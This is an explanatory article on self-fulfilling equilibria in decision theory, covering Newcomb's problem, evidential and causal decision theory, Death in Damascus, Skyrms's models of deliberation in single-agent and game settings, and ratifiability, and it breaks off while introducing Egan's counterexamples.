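# Self-fulfilling equilibria in agents whose beliefs depend on their own choices

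## How expecting to do something can make it the best thing to do

A self-fulfilling equilibrium is a state in which an agent, such as a person, an organisation or a computer program, expects to act in a certain way and, because of that expectation, has most reason to do so. The idea belongs mainly to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and desires ought to choose. Sociologists and economists studied a similar idea earlier, in public forecasts that change the events they are about. An agent can have several such equilibria in the same situation. It may do best to do X if it expects to do X, and best to do Y if it expects to do Y. Its beliefs would be correct in either case, so checking them for errors does not determine which equilibrium it will end in, or which it ought to end in.

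An agent's *act credence* is the probability it assigns to performing a given act. In most choices, act credences are irrelevant. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore how likely they are to carry it, because the weather does not vary with that probability. Act credences matter when the choice is evidence about something else that affects the payoff.

### Choices as evidence

One event can be evidence for another without influencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of tossing a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next, though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Choices can also be evidence of things they don't influence. If a medical condition tends to cause both an illness and a certain habit, taking up the habit is evidence of the illness but doesn't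 cause it. Similarly, two people who know they think alike can each treat their own decision as evidence of what the other will decide, even if they are in separate rooms.

The link is clearer when a predictor is involved. Suppose someone studied an agent yesterday and wrote down a forecast of what it would do today. The agent can't change that forecast now. But if the predictor is usually right, the agent's choice is good evidence of what was forecast, and so is any earlier evidence about what it will choose. An agent that becomes more confident that it will do X should therefore become more confident that the predictor forecast X.

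### Newcomb's problem and the two decision theories

Philosophers disagree about what to do with evidence of this kind. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

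| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick saw two lines of reasoning, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates. The first is that an agent should take only the opaque box, because it will most likely find that box full if it does and empty if it takes both. The second is that the agent should take both boxes, because the contents are already in place and, whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more.

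Each line of reasoning has a formula behind it. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome conditional on its being done. If S ranges over the possible states of the world and u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S, the evidential value of A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S).

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, and it weighs states outside the agent's influence by their unconditional probabilities:

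U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) differs from causal decision theory (CDT) only in using P(S | A) where CDT uses P(S). Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box. If m is the agent's probability that the million is there, the causal value of taking one box is 1,000,000m and the causal value of taking both is 1,000,000m + 1,000, so an agent that follows CDT takes both.

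EDT and CDT can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher evidential value once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that predictions good enough to make the two theories disagree are feasible without any fantastic elements, and it defends taking both boxes in such cases. It also concedes that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus. Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both.

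In Newcomb's problem, an agent following CDT gets the same answer whatever it expects itself to do. As the agent grows more confident that it will take one box, m rises and the causal value of both options rises by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at $1,000.

### Choices that undermine themselves

In other problems, what an agent ought to do, in light of its beliefs, depends on what it believes it will do. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the term *decision dependence* for the thesis that there are such problems. Expecting to choose an option can make the case for it stronger or weaker.

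The best-known self-frustrating case is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, names a city, and the man dies only if he is there. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Armendt (2019) traces his reasoning in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. If the man thinks the book names Damascus, Aleppo looks better. But once he expects to go to Aleppo, he has evidence that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus looks better. Leaning towards Damascus then makes Aleppo look better again.

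The story gives no numbers, so suppose the book is right 90% of the time for either city, and that survival is worth 1 and death 0. If a is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. The causal value of Aleppo is then 0.9 − 0.8a, and that of Damascus is 0.1 + 0.8a, so Aleppo loses value as he becomes more confident that he will go there. The two values are equal at a = 1/2, where, as Armendt observes, his assessments give him no reason to change his mind further. Neither city is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best on the supposition that he has chosen it. EDT also doesn't help him choose, since his chance of survival conditional on each city is the same 10%.

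### The matching-predictor problem

Changing the payoffs is enough to make an expectation self-reinforcing. In a made-up example, the *matching-predictor problem*, a predictor has already forecast whether an agent will do A or B, and is right 90% of the time whichever the agent does. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor forecast A | Predictor forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 100 | 0 |
| Do B | 50 | 60 |

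Act A is risky because it is the better choice only if the predictor expected A. Act B is safer, and slightly better than A if the predictor expected B. Since neither act is better under both predictions, the dominance argument that settles Newcomb's problem for a causal decision theorist doesn't apply here.

Let p be the agent's credence that it will do A. The predictor forecast A either because the agent will do A and the forecast is right, or because the agent will do B and the forecast is wrong, so

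P(forecast A) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

With that probability in the CDT formula,

U(A) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 10 + 80p,

U(B) = 50 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + 60 × (0.9 − 0.8p) = 59 − 8p.

A gains value steeply as the agent comes to expect it, while B loses a little.

| Credence p in doing A | P(forecast A) | U(A) | U(B) | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 59 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 30 | 57 | B |
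| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 55 | B |
| 49/88 ≈ 0.557 | 0.545 | 54.5 | 54.5 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 70 | 53 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 90 | 51 | A |

An *equilibrium* is a state of an agent that further deliberation, learning or retraining leaves unchanged. This agent has three. At p = 0 it is sure that it will do B, and B is better by 49, so it has no reason to reconsider. At p = 1 it is sure that it will do A, and A is better by 39. Setting the two values equal, 10 + 80p = 59 − 8p, gives the third equilibrium, p = 49/88. An agent with exactly that credence finds the acts tied, and its credence is accurate if it breaks the tie by a process that selects A about 56% of the time.

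A related notion is the *fixed point*, a belief or prediction that remains correct once you account for its own effects or implications. "I shall certainly do A" is a fixed point here, because an agent with this belief infers that the predictor probably forecast A, finds A best, and does A. "I shall certainly do B" is also a fixed point. "I shall do A with probability 0.75" is not, because an agent with that belief finds A clearly better and will certainly do A.

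The three equilibria differ in stability. An equilibrium is *stable* if small departures from it die out and *unstable* if they grow. Suppose that the agent's credence drifts towards whichever act currently looks better, as in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's step-by-step model of deliberation. If the credence drops slightly below 1, A is still far better, so the credence returns to 1. Similarly, a credence slightly above 0 returns to 0. The tie is unstable. At a credence of 0.56, A is worth 54.8 and B is worth 54.5, so the credence rises further. At 0.55, A is worth 54.0 and B is worth 54.6, so it falls further. Death in Damascus reverses this pattern, since the tie at one half is stable and being certain of going to either city makes the other look better.

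The unstable point, 0.557, is the border between two *basins of attraction*. The basin of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a process ends there. Every starting credence below 0.557 leads to B, and every one above it leads to A. An agent that starts undecided, at p = 0.5, therefore ends at B.

The agent's expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 = 90 conditional on doing A, and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 conditional on doing B. Agents that settle on A therefore do much better on average than agents that settle on B. Yet an agent that starts from even odds and reasons causally settles on B, even though it makes no mistake in its calculation. An agent that follows EDT compares 90 with 59 and does A whatever its initial credence, as long as the conditional probabilities stay at 90% while it deliberates.

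A causal theorist can answer much as in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is nearly sure that it will do B, the predictor has very probably forecast B, so switching to A would yield 10 rather than 90. The reply is sound, but CDT faces a difficulty here that it doesn't face in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends the same act whatever the agent expects. In this case it approves of A for an agent that expects A and of B for an agent that expects B, and its formula doesn't determine which the agent should expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases with several self-ratifying options as an open problem, both for CDT and for any other theory on which an act can be evidence about its own outcome.

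All this depends on a loop that Huttegger describes. An agent's credences about what it will do affect the probabilities it assigns to states, and those probabilities determine the expected utilities of its acts. If the agent knows how it chooses, it can use those utilities to work out what it is likely to do. Armendt argues that an agent should follow this loop because a rational choice should draw on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when it chooses. Beliefs about its own coming act are relevant whenever a good predictor is involved.

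### Prophecies and public forecasts

Social scientists studied such loops well before decision theorists did. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told the story of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors hear that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He noted that predictions can affect the fate of a bank but not the return of Halley's comet. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true, and he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

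The matching-predictor problem fits that definition badly, because the agent's belief need not be false at any stage. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) loosens the condition: the belief may be merely arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. But Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand the process and think their belief simply reflects the facts. This excludes driving on the left in Britain, where all drivers know they keep left because the others do. An agent facing the matching predictor is more like those drivers than like Merton's depositors, since it can understand the whole loop and still be in it. Its expectation also works differently from the depositors' fear, which causes the collapse. The forecast already exists, so the agent's expectation can't influence it and only indicates what it probably was.

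Economists asked the narrower question of whether a forecast can be correct if publishing it changes the outcome. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to an authoritative forecast, the forecaster corrects for their reaction, people react to the correction, and so on without end. In separate papers in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued in reply that a correct public forecast can exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the simplest form of the argument in *Performative Prediction*. Let the forecast y and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(y) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes y. The forecast comes true if R(y) = y. At y = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at y = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous,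 R(y) − y must therefore equal zero for some y, and that forecast comes true.

The proof depends on demanding assumptions about the forecaster and the world. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the announcement, and might never find the correct value even though it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of general exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think real social reactions violate the continuity assumption so often that the theorem rarely applies. Death in Damascus shows how a discontinuous reaction can rule out a correct forecast. A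 man who always heads for the safer city goes to Aleppo whenever the forecast probability of his going there is below one half, and stays in Damascus whenever it is above. His reaction therefore never matches the forecast, unless he is willing to randomise when the forecast is exactly one half.

When the theorem holds, it guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Suppose an election has a bandwagon effect, so that when a pollster publishes a forecast y for a candidate's share of the vote, the actual share follows the made-up curve R(y) = 3y² − 2y³. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come true. If the pollster publishes 60%, the result is 64.8%, and if the pollster then publishes 64.8% in a rerun, the result is 71.6%. Starting from 40%, repeated reruns move the result towards zero. The 50% forecast is therefore unstable, like the middle forecast in the matching-predictor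 problem. With an underdog effect such as R(y) = 1 − y, 50% is the only correct forecast.

The underdog curve also shows that a fixed point can exist even if repeated correction never reaches it. A pollster who starts with a forecast of 40% and keeps correcting it goes to 60%, then back to 40%, and never reaches the fixed point at 50%. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem as a claim about converging sequences of corrected forecasts, but Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) rejected that reading as a tempting mistake in *Reflexive Prediction*. Similarly, machine-learning researchers who repeatedly retrain a model on data that its own predictions have changed may never reach a fixed point, even if one exists.

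A fixed point can be correct without being good. In Palacio-Vera's model, if almost everyone does what they expect others to do, any forecast they fully believe comes true, so a forecaster with enough credibility in effect picks the outcome. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently learn to make forecasts that match the outcomes they induce, even when reactions to the forecasts are discontinuous. However, Perdomo also constructs a case in which such forecasts match the outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in them. Their squared error in that case is at least as large as any alternative forecasting rule would have on the data that rule would itself produce.

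## Skyrms's model of deliberation as a process

An undecided agent in the matching-predictor problem ends at A or B if its credence drifts towards whichever act currently looks better. Skyrms explained that it should drift this way because thinking about a choice produces new evidence about it, and an agent that keeps using this evidence moves towards an equilibrium. Skyrms first modelled deliberation like this in 1982, partly to argue that an agent following EDT in Newcomb's problem can get stuck in indecision. *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Skyrms 1990) extended the theory to games.

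### Why an agent should keep deliberating

In most decisions, an agent need only calculate the expected utility of each act once and do the best one. But the calculation can itself produce information that bears on the utilities, as Skyrms (1992) explains in *Equilibria and the dynamics of rational deliberation*. For example, an agent facing the matching predictor at even odds finds that B is better. This is evidence that it will do B, so it should recalculate the expected utilities.

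An agent that stopped after the first round would be ignoring free information. I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its own expected utility by accepting free information before it chooses. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, notes that Skyrms generalised this theorem, which gives an agent a reason to keep deliberating as long as further rounds provide free information. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, states the consequence that an agent is incoherent if it stops while it still thinks feedback might change its decision. If deliberation is free, a coherent agent therefore can't decide on an act that isn't an equilibrium of its deliberation. This is the strongest part of Skyrms's case, because it derives equilibrium from expected utility maximisation without a separate rule that a choice must be stable.

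### Rules that seek the good

A *state of indecision* is the set of act credences that an agent has at one stage of deliberation. It also describes what the agent would do if something forced it to choose at that moment: an agent with credence 0.3 in an act would do that act with probability 0.3. The *utility of the status quo* is the expected utility of choosing in this way. If the agent gives probability P(X) to each act X, then

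U(status quo) = Σ P(X) × U(X).

For the matching-predictor problem at even odds, this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 55 = 52.5.

After each calculation the agent adjusts its credences by some rule. Skyrms leaves the choice of rule open but requires that it *seek the good*, which means meeting two conditions:

- It raises the probability of an act only if that act has a higher utility than the status quo.
- If any acts have a higher utility than the status quo, it raises their combined probability.

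The conditions are justified because an agent's present utilities are its best estimate of the utilities it will have when it finishes deliberating. The agent should therefore become more confident that it will do one of the acts that now look better.

Skyrms proved that if the feedback from act credences to beliefs about the world is continuous, every such rule has at least one equilibrium, which is also an equilibrium for every other rule that seeks the good. Existence follows from a fixed-point theorem like the one that guarantees a correct public forecast. The equilibria are shared because every rule that seeks the good comes to rest at exactly those states in which no act is better than the status quo. If some act is better, the second condition makes the agent's credences change. If none is, the first condition prevents any act's probability from rising, and since the probabilities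 must add up to 1, none can fall either.

### The Nash and Darwin rules

Skyrms worked mainly with two rules. The *Nash rule* adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It uses the *covetability* of an act, which is the amount by which the act's utility exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability of act X is

P′(X) = (k × P(X) + cov(X)) / (k + Σ cov),

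where the sum covers all the acts and k is an "index of caution". A higher k makes for smaller steps. In the matching-predictor problem at even odds, B has a covetability of 2.5 and A has none. With k = 1 the credence in A falls at once from 0.5 to 0.143, and with k = 50 it falls only to 0.476.

The *Darwin rule* comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on evolutionary games, in which strategies that do better than average become more common:

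P′(X) = P(X) × U(X) / U(status quo).

This rule has the same form as Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, if we treat an act's utility as a measure of how strongly the latest calculation supports the hypothesis that the agent will do it. Pacuit points out that deliberators have no proposition to update on, so this is only an analogy. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) also lists a rule due to Brown and von Neumann as frequently used.

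The Nash and Darwin rules differ when an agent is certain what it will do. The Darwin rule multiplies the old probability, so it never changes a probability of 0 or 1. Under this rule, an agent certain of taking one box in Newcomb's problem would stay certain, even though taking both has the higher causal utility. Under the Nash rule, the agent would shift some probability towards taking both. The Darwin rule therefore seeks the good only among acts with nonzero initial probability. Skyrms counted this in the rule's favour, since someone who is certain what they will do has no need to deliberate.

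The Darwin rule also needs utilities that are never negative, and its step size depends on where the utility scale's zero is set. Adding 900 to every payoff in the matching-predictor problem leaves the choice unchanged, but the first step from even odds then lowers the credence only to 0.499.

### Deliberating about the matching predictor

With the original payoffs, an agent that starts at even odds lowers its credence in A to 0.5 × 50 / 52.5 = 0.476 in the first stage. If the agent starts at 0.7, A is worth 66, B is worth 53.4 and the status quo is worth 62.22, so the credence in A rises to 0.7 × 66 / 62.22 = 0.743. In further stages, the credence keeps falling in the first case and rising in the second.

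| Stage | Credence in A, starting at 0.5 | Credence in A, starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.134 | 0.951 |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.970 |
| 8 | 0.013 | 0.983 |

An agent's prospects can worsen at some stages even if it seeks the good at every stage. On the way from even odds to B, the utility of the status quo falls from 52.5 to 49.8 at stage 4 before it climbs towards 59. As the agent turns away from A, it gains evidence that the predictor did not forecast A, which lowers the utility of A and, at first, of the status quo. When the agent moves towards A instead, the utility of the status quo rises from 62.2 towards 90.

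With only two acts, any rule that seeks the good moves the agent's credence away from the border at 0.557. If the rule is also continuous, the agent ends at the same act as under the Darwin rule.

An agent that starts at even odds can reach the better equilibrium. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, describes a "nice demon" that predicts an agent's act perfectly and arranges to reward it, with 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. If q is the agent's credence in Act 1, the acts are worth q and 2(1 − q), so deliberation leads to Act 1 when q starts above 2/3 and to Act 2 when it starts below. An agent that starts at even odds therefore ends at Act 2 and receives 2. In Skyrms's example, however, the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in Act 1, which the Darwin rule moves to 0.976 and on towards 1. That agent receives 1, although it knew from the start that the demon would give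 twice as much for Act 2.

Deliberation may also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. In Death in Damascus, a man who starts with a credence of 0.9 in going to Aleppo and follows the Darwin rule moves to 0.664, then 0.536, then 0.507, and approaches the equilibrium at one half. If he follows the Nash rule with very little caution, k = 0.01, he jumps from 0.9 to 0.015, then to 0.987, and keeps swinging between the extremes. Models that treat deliberation as continuous in time avoid such jumps, because his credence can't move past the equilibrium without first reaching it.

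### Two deliberators

Skyrms mainly applied the model to games, where each player is uncertain about what the other will do. Suppose two players have *common knowledge* of each other's starting state of indecision and deliberation rule, meaning that each knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. After one round of deliberation, each player can repeat the other's calculation, find the other's new state of indecision, and use it as a forecast of what the other will do. Skyrms calls this updating by emulation.

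Pacuit (2015) gives an example in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*. Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French. Eating together is worth 2 to the one who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. At the start, Ann's probability of choosing the Indian restaurant is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.9. If each did what looked best given these probabilities, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant to meet Bob, and Bob would go to the French one to meet Ann. Emulation lets each of them anticipate this. Under the Nash rule with k = 50, Ann's probability of choosing Indian rises to 0.221 and Bob's falls to 0.878, and each then recalculates. In Pacuit's simulation, they both end at the Indian restaurant. If Bob had started at 0.7, cautious deliberators would both have ended at the French one.

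Either result is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Skyrms proved more generally that if players share their starting probabilities, use rules that seek the good, update by emulation and have common knowledge of all this, they are in deliberational equilibrium exactly when their states of indecision form a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists had long assumed that rational players would reach such an equilibrium, and Skyrms's model offered a process by which they could.

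Skyrms discusses a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that derives a weaker result from weaker assumptions. Each player receives some private information and then maximises expected utility. If the players start with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge that they will all maximise expected utility, they are at a *correlated equilibrium*, meaning that a player told privately what she is going to do would have no reason to do anything else. If they also already know what they are all going to do, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

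### An empty threat

Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of which look unreasonable. Harper tests the Darwin rule on a game in which Column threatens to act aggressively if Row does not comply. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column is aggressive (a) | Column backs down (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Row complies (C) | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Row defies (D) | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

Row complying and Column being aggressive is a Nash equilibrium, since Row would get 0 by defying. But Column's threat isn't credible, because carrying it out would lower Column's payoff by 0.5. In the sensible equilibrium, Row defies and Column backs down, and the Darwin rule leads there from even odds.

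| Stage | Probability that Row defies | Probability that Column backs down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Row is indifferent at first, because if Column is equally likely to back down or not, defying has an expected payoff of 0.5, the same as not defying. Column isn't indifferent, since backing down is better whenever Row might defy. As Column shifts toward backing down, defying becomes more attractive to Row. In this game, deliberation selects the equilibrium one would hope for.

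Harper goes too far in stating that the Darwin rule leads to this result from any start at which Column is not certain to be aggressive. Suppose Row starts with a probability of 0.1 of defying and Column with a probability of 0.1 of backing down. Row's probability of defying drops to 0.022 and then to 0.005. As Column comes to expect compliance, its two acts become almost equal in expected payoff. Its probability of backing down levels off at about 0.106, and Row complies with the empty threat.

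Skyrms had a way to include the order of moves, which removes this problem. If Row moves first, Column's choice matters only if Row defies, so Column should compare its acts on the supposition that Row has defied. Aggression is then worth 0 and backing down is worth 0.5. From any starting probability above zero, the Darwin rule raises the probability of backing down to 1 in a single step, and defiance then grows more likely at every stage. Harper still objects that Row deliberates for too long. Row's probability of defying rises through 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and Row is still not certain at the eighth stage, although Column's choice is settled and there is nothing left to learn. Since the reason to keep deliberating was to gain information, Harper argues that the model needs a rule for stopping early.

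### Harper's case against the starting point

A more serious objection concerns a game from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. Player 1 chooses A, L or R. Choosing A ends the game. If player 1 chooses L or R, player 2 must respond with l or r without knowing which of the two player 1 chose.

| | Player 2 responds l | Player 2 responds r |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
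| Player 1 chooses L | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0.4 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.6 |

If both players start with equal probabilities for all their strategies, A is worth 0.6 to player 1, while L and R are worth 0.5 each. The Darwin rule raises the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.375 and lowers L and R to 0.3125 each. Player 2 wants to play l against L and r against R. Because L and R stay equally likely, player 2 keeps giving l and r equal probability. Player 1 therefore converges on A. The result is a Nash equilibrium, and the Nash rule also leads to it.

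Harper argues that rational players would reach L and l instead. Using an argument from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, he tests each strategy by supposing that it is player 1's part of the rational solution and that player 2 has worked this out. R fails because player 2 would respond with r, leaving player 1 with 0.2 when A would have given 0.6. L passes because player 2 would respond with l and player 1 would get 1. A fails because player 1 could do better by choosing L. Player 2 would learn only that player 1 did not choose A. Since R makes no sense for player 1, player 2 should conclude that player 1 chose L and respond with l, so player 1 would get 1 instead of 0.6.

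This argument relies on the disputed assumption that player 2 will interpret a surprising move as rational and not as a mistake, but the case against R doesn't. A player who randomises between L and A, choosing L 55% of the time, expects 0.82 against l and 0.27 against r, which is better than R does against either response. An agent that starts by giving R as much probability as L is therefore ignoring something it could have worked out from the payoffs. Harper concludes that a defender of the Darwin rule must explain why equal starting odds are unreasonable here, and that doing so would mean reasoning about the game in the classical way before deliberation begins.

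### The clash with Jeffrey's rule

Harper also objects that deliberation in games doesn't fit a standard account of learning, Richard Jeffrey's rule. The rule covers cases in which an agent shifts its probabilities over some alternatives without becoming certain of any, and it keeps the probabilities conditional on each alternative fixed. The feedback in the matching-predictor problem obeys this rule, since the predictor's accuracy stays fixed and only the agent's credences about its own acts change.

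The feedback in the threat game does not. Let x be Row's probability that Column backs down given that Row defies, and y the same probability given that Row complies. To three decimal places, the second and third stages require

0.692 = 0.455y + 0.545x,

0.782 = 0.376y + 0.624x.

The solution is x = 1.2, which cannot be a probability. Row's opinion of Column changes by more than Row's new opinion of itself can explain, because Row has also worked through Column's reasoning. Skyrms replied that an agent can be coherent even if nobody can specify what it learned, and he proved general results about this kind of "black box" learning. Harper accepts that these results may help, but notes that the model still lacks the more detailed account that Jeffrey's rule would have given. The objection applies to games played by emulation, but not to the simpler case of a single agent and a fixed predictor.

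### Inductive deliberation

In a paper of 1991, Skyrms tied deliberation more closely to ordinary learning from experience. Each player works out which act is currently best for the other and counts it as if it had been observed once. If the other player has m possible acts, and an act has come out best n times in N rounds, its probability is

(n + 1) / (N + m).

This rule is due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and starts from equal probabilities. A more general version gives each act its own starting weight. Tied acts share the count in proportion to their current probabilities.

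Inductive deliberation avoids the conflict with Jeffrey's rule because a player learns about the other from a record of the other's best acts, not from a shift in its own act credences. The player calculates these acts rather than observing them. A single agent could use the same method on the matching-predictor problem by counting its own better act at each step. Starting from even odds, its credence in A would fall to 0.333, 0.25 and then 0.2 as it moved towards B, and the border would still be at 0.557.

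The method does better with the empty threat. An act is *weakly dominated* if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Skyrms proved that if inductive players start by giving every act some probability and their deliberation converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium that contains no weakly dominated act. Backing down weakly dominates aggression, so Column counts as backing down in every round, however unlikely Row is to defy. Once the probability of backing down passes one half, Row's best act is to defy. Starting at 0.1 and 0.1 therefore leads to defiance, whereas the Darwin rule leads from the same start to compliance.

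Inductive deliberation can also reach an equilibrium where an evolutionary process does not. Skyrms had found that a process related to the Darwin rule behaves chaotically in some quite simple games. At Harper's request, he ran the inductive rule on one of them, and it went straight to an equilibrium that the evolutionary process missed. Harper suggests that the chaos may reflect how little rationality the evolutionary model assumes. The discussion of *Evolution and the low road to Nash*, a LessWrong post, likewise concludes that if agents of low rationality fail to converge, that is not a compelling argument about highly rational ones. However, a more sophisticated rule may describe people less accurately. In *Social deliberation*, Alexander (2009) compared simple imitation with a Bayesian rule and a relative of the Nash rule in two games, and found that imitation matched people's behavior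 better.

In the Kreps-Wilson game, inductive deliberation from equal odds fails just as the Darwin rule does. A is player 1's best act in every round, and l and r tie, so player 2 stays at even odds. But the outcome changes if L starts even slightly more likely than R. Player 2's best response is then l in every round, and the probability of l climbs past 0.6, above which L is better than A for player 1. The Darwin rule needs a much larger initial difference between L and R. If player 1 starts at 0.33 for A, 0.34 for L and 0.33 for R, and player 2 at even odds, the probability of l stalls near 0.51 and player 1 still ends at A.

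Harper also uses Skyrms's theorem to reach L and l by elimination. R isn't part of any Nash equilibrium, so an agent facing an inductive deliberator can delete it. Then l weakly dominates r, and deleting r leaves L as the best act. But this agent is analysing the game before it deliberates, and starting with equal odds over all the original strategies still leads to A. Harper concludes that even the inductive model needs some constraint on reasonable starting probabilities. The matching-predictor problem also needs one if deliberation is to yield a single recommendation, but the payoffs are less useful there because an agent can't eliminate either act in this way.

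## Equilibrium as a requirement on rational choice

In Skyrms's model, an agent has a reason to keep deliberating, and deliberation tends to stop at an equilibrium. Some decision theorists make the stronger claim that a choice is rational only if it still looks best once the agent takes into account that it is making that choice. An agent could apply this test without working through the stages of a deliberation.

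### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who gave EDT its standard form, proposed such a test in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Newcomb's problem, as Skyrms recounts, had convinced him that the best choice isn't always the one with the highest evidential value. Jeffrey separated deciding on an act from performing it, since something may intervene between the two. If dA is the final decision to do A, the value of performing B after deciding on A is

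V(B | dA) = Σ P(S | B & dA) × u(B, S).

A is ratifiable if V(A | dA) is at least as high as V(B | dA) for every alternative B.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem detects only what the agent decides, so that what the agent then does gives no further information about the boxes. An agent that has decided on one box should then expect $1,000 more from taking both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. But if the predictor also foresees slips, an agent that decides on one box and takes both has evidence that the opaque box is empty, and one-boxing may be ratifiable too. Joyce argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose CDT.

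Harper made the causal element explicit in 1986. In his version, the supposition that the agent has chosen A is evidence about the state of the world, but the agent compares its acts by their effects in that state:

U(B | A chosen) = Σ P(S | A) × u(B, S),

where the states S are outside the agent's influence. A is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher value than A on this formula. In the matching-predictor problem, supposing that the agent has chosen an act gives the same values as its being certain of doing that act. Both acts therefore pass, A by a margin of 39 and B by a margin of 49, so the test doesn't select between them. It needs a second rule, and Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, mentions two candidates. An agent could choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility by its current beliefs, which at even odds is B (55 against 50). Or it could choose the ratifiable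 act with the highest expected utility on the supposition that it has chosen that act, which is A (90 against 59).

The test can also rule out every act except a bad one. Schwarz illustrates an objection of Skyrms's with an agent who can open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive one cent. An almost perfect predictor has already decided what to put in the boxes. If it expected the agent to open the black box, it put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it expected the agent to open the white box, it put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. If it expected the agent to open neither, it left both empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable act, because an agent that chooses it can be almost sure that the boxes are empty. Yet opening either box would almost certainly bring at least a dollar.

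### Egan's counterexamples

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several cases in which, he argued, CDT recommends an irrational act. In the Psychopath Button, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is confident that he isn't one, but he thinks pressing the button would be strong evidence that he is.

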